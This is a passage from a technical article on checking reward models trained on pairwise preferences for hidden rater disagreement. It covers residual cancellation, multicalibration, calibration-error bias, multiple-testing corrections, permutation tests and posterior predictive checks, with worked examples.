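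In real data, the true beliefs are unknown, and one choice per person isn't enough to identify them. Such data show only how often each choice occurs with each label, and many different sets of beliefs fit those frequencies equally well. For one painting, BGPO assigned 37% of viewers a belief that led to sadness, an emotion none of the annotators had chosen. Measuring the loss that remains within labels requires several choices from each rater.

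### Why training makes the residuals cancel

The cancellation in the 70/30 example is a case of the earlier rule that, after training, the residuals multiplied by any feature difference sum to zero. The rule extends to neural reward models because their last layer is usually linear, so the reward is a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network computes from the text. If d_j is answer A's value for feature j minus answer B's, and w_j is that feature's weight, the predicted log-odds of A are the sum of w_j × d_j.

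For a single choice, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p − choice, which is the residual with its sign reversed. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to w_j is d_j. Multiplying the two and adding up over the training data gives the slope of the total loss in w_j, and at the minimum every such slope is zero:

sum of (choice − p) × d_j = 0, for every feature j

The example has one feature, caution, and d is 1 in every pair because A is always the cautious answer. The condition therefore requires the residuals to sum to zero, and they do: 700 × 0.21 − 300 × 0.49 = 147 − 147 = 0.

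The product of caution and membership of the bold camp is 1 when a bold rater makes the choice and 0 otherwise. The residuals multiplied by this product sum to −147. Training doesn't correct this, because the model doesn't include the product as a feature and so has no weight to adjust for it. If the developer added the feature, the condition on its weight would force the bold camp's residuals to sum to zero, and the model would predict 0.9 for one camp and 0.2 for the other. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries, describes the ordinary regression version, in which the residuals sum to zero within every level of a categorical feature that the model includes.

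A further consequence concerns the calibration slope. Multiply each condition by its weight w_j and add them all up, and the result is

sum of (choice − p) × (r_A − r_B) = 0

This is the condition for a calibration slope of 1. A fully fitted model of this kind has an overall slope of 1 on its own training data however much the raters disagree, so a good slope on that data is not evidence that they agree.

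Algorithmic fairness researchers call the general property multiaccuracy. A model has it when its residuals, multiplied by any function on a chosen list, average about zero. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) explains that minimising the logistic loss over weighted sums of those functions is enough to achieve multiaccuracy, but that multiaccuracy gives considerably weaker guarantees than multicalibration, which also requires calibration within each group. For a reward model, the list contains the features of the answers and nothing about the rater.

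### Where the cancellation fails

The argument depends on the logistic function. *The Balance Property* (2026) shows that maximum-likelihood fitting balances predictions and outcomes when the model uses the link function that matches its likelihood, but generally not with other link functions. For yes-or-no outcomes, the matching link is the logistic function. One of the distributional reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose uses the normal curve instead, so its residuals need not cancel exactly.

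It also requires a model without regularisation, the penalty on large weights that developers often add. With a penalty of (λ/2)w² on top of the average loss, the mean of residual times feature difference equals λw instead of zero. In the 70/30 example, λ = 0.1 lowers the prediction from 0.69 to about 0.635. The residual becomes +0.265 for the cautious camp and −0.435 for the bold camp, with an overall mean of +0.055. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights keeps each such mean within λ of zero. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) uses this bound to give a practical method for multiaccuracy.

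Stopping the training early has a similar effect, because the weights haven't yet reached the minimum of the loss. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), which predicts insurance payments with neural networks, treats the resulting bias as well known and multiplies all predictions by one factor to restore the correct total. Multiplying probabilities this way could push some above 1, so the nearest equivalent for a reward model is to rescale the reward differences until the calibration slope is 1.

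On held-out data the condition holds only approximately, even for a model that minimizes the training loss. With 1,000 new choices from the same pool, the mean residual has a standard error of about 0.015 from sampling alone. An overfitted model can satisfy the condition on its training data and still be overconfident on new pairs. The mean residual also depends on the mix of raters. If the two camps supplied equal numbers of new choices, raters would choose A 55% of the time and the mean residual would be −0.14, even though no rater's preferences had changed.

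The two camps can still be told apart under each of these failures. Changing the model's prediction for these pairs shifts both camps' mean residuals by the same amount, so the means always differ by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Comparing raters' residuals with one another on similar pairs is therefore safer than comparing each rater's residuals with zero.

### Pooled probabilities are flatter than a typical rater's

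Dividing raters into two camps is a simplification. Suppose instead that raters' log-odds of choosing A follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A rater at the mean chooses A with probability 0.88. The probability rises to 0.97 for a rater one standard deviation above the mean and falls to 0.62 for a rater one standard deviation below it. The fall of 0.26 is larger than the rise of 0.09 because the logistic curve levels off near 1, so the average probability across all raters is below 0.88.

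Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, give an approximation for the size of the effect:

pooled log-odds ≈ typical log-odds / √(1 + c²σ²), with c = 16√3/(15π) ≈ 0.59

For σ = 1.5, the pooled log-odds are about 0.75 times the typical rater's. Here that means 1.5 instead of 2.0, or a probability of 0.82. Averaging the probabilities numerically gives 0.81, so the true shrinkage is slightly greater. For σ = 0.5, the factor is 0.96, so mild disagreement has little effect on the pooled log-odds.

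Pavlou and colleagues simulated patients grouped by hospital. With the strongest grouping, predictions made for a typical hospital had a calibration slope of 0.79 when applied to patients from new hospitals, meaning that they were too extreme. A model that ignored hospitals had a slope of 0.96. With reward models, the problem is reversed. The pooled model is calibrated across all raters, but its predictions are not extreme enough for a typical rater. Regressing that rater's choices on the pooled log-odds would give a slope of about 1/0.75, or 1.33. *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster* warns that the approximation assumes the groups' deviations are independent of the predictors, which could easily be false if raters choose which prompts to judge.

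More data don't remove the flattening. In simulations by Echenique and colleagues, the error of a pooled Bradley–Terry estimate of the average preference levelled off above zero as the number of choices grew. They also computed a pooled estimate from 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. It pointed in nearly the same direction as the average of the individual estimates, with a cosine similarity of about 0.993 (1 means the same direction). But cosine similarity ignores the length of the estimate, so it doesn't detect shrinkage that affects all the weights equally.

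### The deviation has to persist

These deviations show up in a single rater's residuals only if they last. Suppose a rater's log-odds of choosing A are 3.5 on a pair where the pooled prediction is 0.81. If the rater has the same extra liking for caution on every similar pair, they will choose A on about 97 of 100 such pairs, against a prediction of 81, for a mean residual of +0.16. If the extra liking is temporary and the rater draws a new deviation from the same distribution each time, they will choose A on about 81 of the 100 pairs, so the pooled model is calibrated for this rater.

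In the pool where everyone is at 0.69, each rater might apply the cautious camp's standard to a random 70% of choices and the bold camp's standard to the rest. The mutual information between the choice and the standard in use would still be 0.241 nats, but the rater's identity would account for none of it. Sorting residuals by rater can reveal lasting tastes but not passing moods, although both are hidden context.

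A rater's mean residual can fail to reveal even a lasting preference if that preference favors different sides of different pairs and the pairs aren't oriented to match it. A rater with firm views on many unrelated subjects may then have a mean residual of zero, the same as a rater who chooses at random with the pooled probability. Asking the rater to judge the same pairs again would distinguish the two cases.

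## Measuring calibration within a subgroup

A reward model can be calibrated for a subgroup in more than one sense. In the definitions below, y is the choice (1 for A, 0 for B), p is the predicted probability of A, and G is a subgroup, such as all the choices of one rater. E[...] is an average over the data that meet any condition given after a vertical bar.

### Four conditions

The weakest condition is a mean residual of zero in the subgroup:

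E[y − p | G] = 0

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls a model "accurate in expectation" if it comes within a small tolerance of this. A model can meet the condition and still make large errors if they cancel. In the next table, the model predicts 0.3 for half the pairs and 0.7 for the other half, and two raters judge all of them.

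| | Chooses A when p = 0.3 | Chooses A when p = 0.7 | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rater Y | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Both together | 30% | 70% | 0 |

The model is overconfident about Rater X and underconfident about Rater Y. Each rater's residuals average +0.2 at one level and −0.2 at the other.

Calibration within the subgroup is stricter, because it requires agreement at every predicted level v:

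E[y | G, p = v] = v, for every v

The model misses this condition by 0.2 at each level for both raters, although it meets it exactly when the two are pooled. A model that meets the second condition also meets the first, because residuals that average zero at every level also average zero overall.

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration apply these two conditions to a whole list of subgroups at once. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use a formula that covers both:

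|E[c(x) × w(p) × (y − p)]| ≤ α, for every c and every w on the chosen lists

The function c is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The function w is 1 for predictions in a given range, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and 0 for all others, and α is the tolerance. If the only w is the constant 1, the formula tests the mean residual of each subgroup, which is multiaccuracy. If w runs over all the ranges, the formula tests calibration at every prediction level in each subgroup, which is multicalibration. The model in the table is multiaccurate for Raters X and Y but not multicalibrated.

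Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination (*Multicalibration*, conference version 2018). In one of their examples, a lender gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. As with the cancer predictions, that probability can be calibrated for the whole group and wrong for part of it, so the list must also include smaller subgroups. Groups on the list may overlap. For a reward model, it could contain one rater, all medical prompts, and that rater's choices on medical prompts.

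A small subgroup can pass the check despite a large error, because the formula averages over the whole dataset. A rater who makes 1% of the choices and has a mean residual of 0.5 adds only 0.005 to the average, and so passes with a tolerance of α = 0.01. The definition of multiaccuracy in *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) also averages over the whole dataset. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead average within each subgroup, which is the better choice for checking individual raters.

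### Pairwise calibration

Pairwise calibration describes a collection of reward functions, whereas the four conditions describe one model's probabilities. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines it for an ensemble, a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. For each pair, one compares the total weight of the functions that give A the higher reward with the share of raters who prefer A. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference, averaged over pairs, is at most ε.

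If 69% of raters prefer the cautious answer in every pair, an ensemble that gives weight 0.69 to a reward function favouring caution and 0.31 to one favouring boldness has zero error. A single reward function puts all its weight on one answer, so its error is at least (1 − 0.69)², or 0.096. But a Bradley–Terry model can use that same reward function to predict 0.69 and be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

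The training method for these ensembles uses no rater identifiers, so, like BGPO, it can't distinguish between different populations that produce the same shares. For example, if half the raters prefer A on each of two pairs, they may be the same people both times or opposite halves of the pool. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any ensemble that matches the shares.

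### Which subgroups a correction can repair

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider only subgroups that an algorithm can identify from the data it receives about each case. For a reward model, these include coding prompts, pairs in which one answer is much longer, and any other subgroup a program could identify from the text. If the model is miscalibrated on such a subgroup, a correction applied after training can fix the miscalibration.

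Kim and colleagues do this with an auditor, an ordinary learning algorithm used to predict the residuals from the input. If the auditor finds a pattern, the method shifts the probabilities to reduce it, then audits again with fresh data. It stops when the remaining pattern is within the tolerance. In their tests, which included recognising gender from photographs, the correction improved accuracy for minority groups even though the algorithm never received group membership. This was possible because other features of the input correlated with membership.

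*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of its models. It fits decision trees to the features and the model's predictions, repeats this with the corrected predictions, and stops before the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Log loss improved for 88.7% of more than 120 models on one of Meta's internal platforms.

These methods need an adjustment for pairs. A correction can scale the reward difference on medical prompts, or add a term for an attribute that differs between the answers, such as length. It can't raise the probability of A on every medical prompt, for the same reason that the regression for each rater has no intercept.

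Miscalibration by rater is harder to correct. In the 70/30 example, the two camps choose A on the same pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, so no single prediction can fit both. Moving the prediction from 0.69 to 0.55 makes both errors 0.35 but makes the model miscalibrated overall. An auditor given only the text will find nothing to correct at 0.69, since the residuals average zero for every possible input. A correction can fix the mismatch only if it uses some information about the rater.

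*Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) gives calibration guarantees for groups whose membership can be predicted from the features, but not with certainty. It assumes that, once the features are known, the outcome doesn't depend on the group. This is reasonable for some medical or financial predictions, but it fails when two kinds of rater choose differently on the same pair.

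A model can also be calibrated for each rater when the raters disagree. Suppose the model predicts a 0.7 probability of choosing A on a set of pairs, half of them recipes and half poems. One rater chooses A on 90% of the recipes and 50% of the poems, and a second rater does the reverse. Both choose A 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated for each of them on these pairs, even though their rates differ by 40 percentage points in each category. Adding each combination of rater and prompt category to the list of subgroups would reveal the disagreement, but only if the categories separate recipes from poems.

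If the two raters judged the same pairs, averaging the product of their residuals across those pairs can reveal opposition without naming a category. In this example the average is −0.04, because one rater is 0.2 above the prediction wherever the other is 0.2 below it. The signal is weak, so it takes about 90 shared pairs for the average to lie two standard errors below zero.

### From a diagram to a single number

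A reliability diagram shows calibration at each level of predicted probability. To draw one for a rater, we sort the rater's pairs by the predicted probability that A is chosen and divide them into bins. For each bin k, we compute the average prediction p̄ₖ and the share of choices that went to A, ȳₖ, then plot ȳₖ against p̄ₖ. A point lies on the diagonal when the two are equal. For Rater X, the points lie on a flat line at 50%, and for Rater Y, they rise more steeply than the diagonal.

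The calibration gap from the earlier table of ten choices is usually called the expected calibration error (ECE). With nₖ choices in bin k and n in total, the formula is:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

The ECE is 0.2 for Rater X, 0.2 for Rater Y, and 0 for the two combined. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) prefer to read the first E in ECE as "estimated", because the value is computed from a sample and depends on how the bins are chosen.

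Binning can bias the estimate down or up. Errors inside a bin can cancel, so even with unlimited data the binned error can be too small and is never too large. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove this in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* and show it on an image classifier, whose estimated error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. The upward bias arises because each ȳₖ differs a little from its true value by chance, and taking absolute values stops these differences from cancelling across bins. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins, and the ECE was systematically large. They found this bias to be worst for perfectly calibrated models.

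The largest ECE across many subgroups, though the obvious summary, tends to come from one of the smallest subgroups because their estimates are the noisiest. This happens whether or not the model is miscalibrated on that subgroup.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a weighted maximum that also avoids bins. It takes four steps:

1. Sort a subgroup's choices by predicted probability.
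2. Add up the residuals in that order, starting from zero, and divide each running total by the number of choices n_G. The highest running total minus the lowest is D_G, which equals the largest absolute sum of residuals over any range of predictions, divided by n_G.
3. Compute the standard deviation that chance alone would give the final total if the predictions were right: σ_G = √(Σ p(1 − p)) / n_G.
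4. Take the largest value of D_G/σ_G over all subgroups, including the full dataset, and multiply it by the σ of the full dataset to return to the scale of probabilities.

In a perfectly calibrated subgroup, D_G is on average about 1.6 times σ_G, or somewhat less when there are few choices.

An example with two raters shows why dividing D by σ matters. The first rater is from the cautious camp and chose A on 45 of 50 pairs predicted at about 0.69, so D is at least 0.21, σ is 0.065, and the ratio is at least 3.2. The second fits the model perfectly but has made only five choices, on pairs predicted at about 0.7, and happened to choose A twice. For this rater, D is at least 0.30, σ is 0.205, and the ratio is between 1.5 and about 2. The weighted maximum picks the first rater, while the unweighted maximum picks the second, whose larger D is due to chance.

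Guy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted measures on a model that predicted which of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer. They measured calibration in 1,000 overlapping subgroups before and after recalibrating the model. The weighted measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017. The unweighted maximum rose from 0.41 to 0.53, though chance alone would have produced about 0.2 in the subgroups where those maxima occurred. They call the unweighted version "completely useless", which seems fair on this evidence.

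They acknowledge that, with this weighting, a large subgroup with a small error can outrank a small subgroup with a serious one. For example, a pool of 100,000 choices at p = 0.69 with an error of 0.02 has a ratio of about 13.7, while a bold rater with 20 choices and an error of 0.49 has a ratio of about 4.7, so the maximum comes from the pool. Anyone looking for unusual raters therefore needs the whole list of ratios, not only the largest.

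Tax and colleagues distinguish between using D to judge whether the miscalibration is large and using D/σ to judge whether there is evidence of any. An error of 0.05 could be 20σ in one dataset and 2σ in another. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops formal tests of calibration, compared test results for image classifiers with bias-corrected calibration errors and found no clear relation between them.

### What fifty choices can show

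Suppose the model gives the correct probability for each of a rater's 50 choices, and the predictions are all close to 0.7. If the choices are sorted into ten bins of five, A can win 60% or 80% of the time in a bin but never 70%, so the gap between A's win rate and the prediction is at least 0.1. The expected gap in each bin is 0.17, so the expected ECE is also 0.17.

| Bins | Choices per bin | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated rater |
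|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.42 |

An ECE of 0.17 for a whole dataset would be alarming. For this rater it means nothing.

Real disagreement barely changes the figure. A cautious rater who chooses A with probability 0.9 where the model predicts 0.69 has an expected ECE of 0.23 with the same ten bins. The difference from a well-fitted rater is about one and a half times the amount by which such an ECE varies by chance. The mean residual separates the two much better because positive and negative accidents cancel in it. Its standard error, if the predictions are right, is

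√(Σ p(1 − p)) / n = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065

The cautious rater's expected mean residual of +0.21 is more than three times that. So 50 choices per rater are enough to use the mean residual, but too few for a ten-bin diagram.

Testing many raters produces false alarms, just as testing many attributes does. At the usual 5% level, a rater is flagged if their mean residual is more than about 0.13 from zero. Testing 1,000 well-fitted raters therefore flags about 50, and these will look convincing because each rater's choices lean consistently to one side. Without a baseline for comparison, a list of "outlier raters" is poor evidence of hidden context.

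### Reducing the noise

The first precaution is to compute residuals on held-out data, since training pushes the residuals on the training data towards cancelling. It is safer to hold out whole prompts, with every rater's choices on them, than a random tenth of the choices. If five raters judged a pair and four of their choices were in the training data, the model may have partly memorised the pair.

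Using few bins helps, as the table shows, and bins with equal numbers of choices are better than bins of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues also propose adding bins only while the share choosing A keeps rising from one bin to the next. This suits an overall check, where higher predictions should go with more choices of A, but it works less well for individual raters. If a rater tends to prefer the lower-scoring answer, the share falls as soon as there are two bins, so all of that rater's choices stay in a single bin.

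Chance bias is easier to remove from squared gaps than from absolute ones. The noise in ȳₖ adds its own variance to the squared gap, and one can estimate that variance and subtract it:

corrected squared error = Σ (nₖ/n) × [(p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)² − ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/(nₖ − 1)]

For the well-fitted rater with bins of five, the squared gap is 0.042 on average and so is the correction, which leaves zero. In a single sample the result can be negative, which simply means that the gaps were smaller than chance would usually make them. Kumar and colleagues show that this estimator needs a number of cases that grows with the square root of the number of bins, where the uncorrected one needs a number that grows with the bins themselves. The correction removes the bias but leaves the scatter, so it is most useful when averaged over many raters. Pairwise calibration has the same problem: with five raters per pair and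 a true share of 0.7, a perfect ensemble shows a squared error of 0.042. (Shrinkage, which pulls the estimates of raters with short records towards the average, deals with the scatter.)

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest remedy for the 1,000 tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but a rater is flagged only if their p-value is below 0.00005. A cautious rater would have to choose A at least 47 times out of 50 to be flagged, and only about a quarter of cautious raters would do so. At the ordinary 5% threshold, more than 90% of them would be flagged.

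The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually a better compromise. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged raters. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/1,000, and flags that rater and every rater with a smaller p-value. For example, if the 80th smallest p-value is 0.004, the procedure flags at least 80 raters. Chance alone would put about four of 1,000 well-fitted raters below 0.004, and four is 5% of 80.

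### Shuffling the raters

All of these tests compare a rater with the model, which may be wrong about the pairs. If a rater happened to receive 50 pairs on which everyone's choices departed from the predictions, that rater's mean residual will be far from zero even though they chose as others did. Where several people judged each pair, a permutation test avoids this problem by comparing raters with one another.

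The test starts from the assumption that, once the pair is fixed, it makes no difference who is choosing. Under that assumption one can shuffle the rater labels among the choices on the same pair without changing anything important. Each pair keeps its number of votes for A and B, and each rater keeps the same list of pairs. The steps are as follows:

1. Orient the pairs by a rule that ignores the choices, such as calling the longer answer A, and compute every rater's mean residual.
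2. Choose a statistic that grows when raters differ, such as the variance of those means.
3. Shuffle the labels within every pair and compute the statistic again. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

With only two raters, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose they judged the same 50 pairs and disagreed on 20. Shuffling leaves the 30 pairs they agreed on unchanged and swaps their choices on each of the other 20 with probability 1/2. If the first rater chose the longer answer in 17 of the 20, the probability of a split at least that uneven is about 0.0026. This calculation doesn't use the model's predicted probabilities, so bad calibration can't cause a false alarm.

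The same shuffles can also correct for testing many raters. For each shuffle, the analyst records the largest standardised mean residual of any rater instead of the variance. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold, and a rater whose residual in the real data exceeds it stands out even after allowing for the number of raters tested. This threshold is often lower than Bonferroni's because it reflects the overlap between raters' records.

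A permutation test of mean residuals still depends on the orientation, and it would miss the two raters who split over recipes and poems. It also detects any effect that varies with the rater. If one person always worked late at night or always saw the longer answer on the left, the test can't separate the effect of those conditions from the effect of the person.

The main obstacle is the data, because a pair with a single choice has nothing to shuffle and a pair on which everyone agreed contributes nothing. One can shuffle among different pairs with similar predictions, but the test then again assumes that the model is about equally right on all of them. Simulating choices from the fitted model provides another reference for comparison, but it requires the same kind of assumption. A few hundred pairs judged by several raters each may therefore reveal more about differences between people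 than many thousands of pairs judged once.

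## Posterior predictive checks on a reward model

Unlike a permutation test, a posterior predictive check can use a pair that only one rater judged, because it compares the real choices with choices simulated from the fitted model. If a feature of the real choices rarely occurs in the simulated ones, the model is wrong about something. Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2020), in *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model*, trace the idea back at least to Guttman in 1967, and Gelman, Meng and Stern described the general method in 1996.

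Ordinary training produces one set of parameters, which for a reward model are the network's weights. A Bayesian analysis produces a probability distribution, called the posterior, over all possible sets of parameters. Parameters get more probability if they make the recorded choices likely and seemed plausible before the data were seen. With a lot of data the posterior is usually narrow, so different draws from it give similar predictions.

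### The algorithm

1. Draw one set of parameters from the posterior and compute the predicted probability for every pair in the dataset.
2. Simulate a choice for every slot, meaning every occasion on which a particular rater judged a particular pair. If the predicted probability is 0.69, the simulated choice is A with probability 0.69.
3. Compute the statistic of interest on the simulated choices.
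4. Repeat the first three steps, say 1,000 times.
5. Compute the same statistic on the real choices and find the share of simulated values that are at least as large.

This share is the posterior predictive p-value. If it is 0.4, the real value is unremarkable. If it is close to 0 or 1, the model almost never produces data like the real data in this respect.

Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis*, write the distribution of the simulated data as

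p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

where y stands for the real choices, y_rep for a simulated set and θ for the parameters. Steps 1 and 2 carry out this integral by sampling.

The simulated data keep the structure of the real dataset. If a rater judged 50 pairs, each simulated dataset contains 50 choices under that rater's name, on the same pairs. But a pooled model gives the same probabilities for a pair whoever is judging it, so simulated raters differ only by chance and by which pairs they judged.

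All the choices in one simulated dataset must use the same parameter draw. Drawing new parameters for each rater would give the simulated raters different reward functions, and real disagreement would then look less unusual than it is.

A statistic built from residuals depends on the predicted probabilities as well as on the choices. Mollica and Tardella use the term "discrepancy variable" for a quantity that depends on both the data and the parameters. The analyst therefore computes it twice for every draw, once with the real choices and once with the simulated ones. The p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated value is at least as large as the real one.

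### How the check differs from calibration

Calibration has fixed targets, such as a mean residual of 0 and a calibration slope of 1. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst picks any quantity that can be computed from the choices and uses the model to find the range of values to expect. This works even for quantities with no obvious target, such as the largest mean residual among 200 raters.

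Simulation is useful even for familiar measures. The expected calibration error of a perfectly calibrated rater with 50 choices was 0.17 in ten bins. Simulation would give that figure without algebra and would also show how much the error varies by chance.

The simulated range depends on all of the model's assumptions. A pooled Bradley–Terry model assumes that its probabilities are right, that they apply to every rater, and that choices are independent once the pair is known. An extreme p-value means that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it doesn't identify which.

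### The statistic decides what the check can find

In the pool where 70% of the choices come from cautious raters and 30% from bold ones, raters picked the cautious answer in 690 of 1,000 choices. A model that predicts 0.69 for every pair produces simulated totals with a mean of 690 and a standard deviation of about 15. The real total falls at the centre of this range, so the model passes the check even though it is wrong about every rater. It also passes a check on accuracy. Neither statistic uses the rater's identity, so a model that ignores raters can reproduce both.

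Suppose that 200 raters make 50 choices each and that p(1 − p) averages 0.2, as it does when most predictions are near 0.72 or 0.28. The analyst labels the longer answer in each pair A, computes each rater's mean residual, and takes the standard deviation of the 200 means as the spread.

Simulated raters share one set of probabilities, so their means differ only by chance. The standard error of one mean is √(0.2/50) = 0.063, and the simulated spreads centre on that value. They vary between simulations by about 0.063/√(2 × 199), or 0.003. A real spread of 0.12 would lie about 18 standard deviations above the centre, and none of 1,000 simulations would come near it.

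Chance accounts for some of that 0.12. Variances add, so the true standard deviation between raters is

√(0.12² − 0.063²) = √(0.0144 − 0.0040) ≈ 0.10

If raters' preferences for length are normally distributed, about a third of raters choose the longer answer at a rate more than 10 percentage points from the model's prediction, and about one in twenty are more than 20 points from it. Formal tests for overdispersion (variation beyond what a model allows) use this spread.

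The spread can also reveal differences too small to see in any one rater. A 0.03 difference in a single rater is well within the noise of 50 choices, but a true standard deviation of 0.03 between raters would raise the expected spread to about 0.070, two standard deviations above the simulated centre.

The table compares four statistics for this pool. The last two real values are typical of what normally distributed tastes would produce.

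| Statistic | Simulated centre | Typical variation | Real choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 0.4 points | 72% |
| Spread of raters' mean residuals | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| Largest mean residual of any rater, ignoring sign | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Correlation between two halves of each rater's choices | 0 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

The largest residual helps show what kind of disagreement produces a spread. Suppose 190 raters fit the model perfectly, five choose the longer answer 95% of the time, and five choose it 5% of the time. The spread is again about 0.12, but the largest residual is close to 0.5. A developer would want to read the work of those ten raters before drawing conclusions about the other 190.

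To calculate the correlation, the analyst randomly splits each rater's choices into two sets of 25 and computes the mean residual for each set. If raters who lean towards long answers in one set also do so in the other, the two means correlate across raters.

This correlation is useful alongside the spread because overconfidence alone can make the real spread exceed the simulated one. Suppose a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.9 in every pair, but every rater chooses the favourite with probability 0.7. Length is irrelevant and the pairs go to raters at random. The simulated spreads centre on √(0.09/50) = 0.042, while the real spread is about 0.07. The spread check fails badly even though the raters have identical preferences, but the two halves remain uncorrelated. Rescaling the rewards to a calibration slope of 1 before simulating removes the false alarm.

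Like any mean residual, all these rater statistics depend on the orientation of the pairs.

### What published checks have tested

Johnson and colleagues give a clear case of two statistics leading to different verdicts on one model. They fitted the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings, to the 21 races of a Formula 1 season. This model fills the places from first to last, giving each remaining driver a chance in proportion to strength. They also fitted an extended version that can fill the places in another order, such as last place first. These are the real and expected counts for two drivers:

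| | Real | Standard model | Extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, wins | 11 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Hamilton, top three | 17 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Hamilton, top ten | 20 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| Räikkönen, top three | 12 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Räikkönen, top ten | 17 | 15.0 | 18.5 |

The standard model passes a check on top-ten finishes but clearly fails one on wins. The table gives only averages, not the full simulated range, so the probability of an extreme season has to be calculated roughly. If Hamilton had a fixed 5.2/21 chance of winning each race, he would win 11 or more races in about 0.6% of seasons. Uncertainty about the parameters would raise that figure somewhat.

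A failed check doesn't identify the cause of the misfit. In the same paper, 83 students ranked five words by how strongly they associated them with "song". The standard model's probability that "score" came third was off by 0.34. The extended model fitted much better, which is consistent with the idea that people don't rank from the top down. But the statistic pools all the students, and a mixture of groups with different associations might produce a similar misfit.

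Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, checked the model against win counts for each pair of five classification algorithms. Each of 20 datasets served as a rater, and the more accurate algorithm on that dataset won the comparison. All ten win counts fell inside the model's 90% intervals. This check could have revealed a pair whose results didn't fit a single scale of strength, but not whether some algorithms do better on particular kinds of dataset, because each win count combines results from all the datasets. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, was the most accurate algorithm on four datasets and the least accurate on six, and the counts would be the same whether or not those datasets had anything in common. Wainer also warns that, despite the good result, the model's probabilities may be poorly calibrated for new datasets.

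Gee and colleagues used a statistic that depends on the order of events. They modelled online chess results with a separate ability for each player, fitted the model to 1,000 of a grandmaster's games, and simulated the next 1,000 with 4,000 posterior draws. They then computed the player's rating after every game in each simulation. The simulated ratings varied widely but followed the general trend of the real ones. This check could expose a long rise or fall in strength that the model misses, but it is much less suited to showing whether winning one game affects the next, which was the paper's main question. To test that, they shuffled each player's results 1,000 times and refitted the model to each shuffled set.

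Few of these papers measure how often a statistic detects a wrong model. Mollica and Tardella measured this for five statistics by simulating rankings from several models and testing whether the extended Plackett–Luce model fitted them. The most sensitive statistic was the count of how often each item took each position. Counts of first places and of pairwise wins, both common in practice, did worse. One of the paper's new statistics did very badly, in part because the property it tests also holds in some of the rival models. For the same reason, a useful statistic for rater disagreement is one that a pool of identical raters can't reproduce.

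If raters compare the same few items repeatedly, some statistics can reveal disagreement without rater identifiers. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of raters then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 0.5 for every pair. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) includes a measure of such cycles among its diagnostics for rankings of 20 language models. The judges were also AI models, and Huang, Sun and Yang compared each diagnostic with a preset threshold instead of simulated data. When GPT-5 judged and all the prompts were used, the diagnostics marked the Bradley–Terry model as probably wrong in two of eight task categories and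 possibly wrong in two more. A cycle check is rarely possible in ordinary preference data, because most answers appear in only one pair.

### What stands in for a posterior

Standard software can draw from the posterior of a small Bradley–Terry model in seconds. Exact sampling is infeasible for a neural reward model, so developers use approximations.

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained separately from different random starting points, and each model counts as one draw. The method is simple but takes a lot of compute, so ensembles are small; Zhou and Biyik used five members. Five parameter sets give little information about the tails of a distribution, however many choices one simulates from each. The differences between members also reflect randomness in training, which need not match the uncertainty that a posterior describes.

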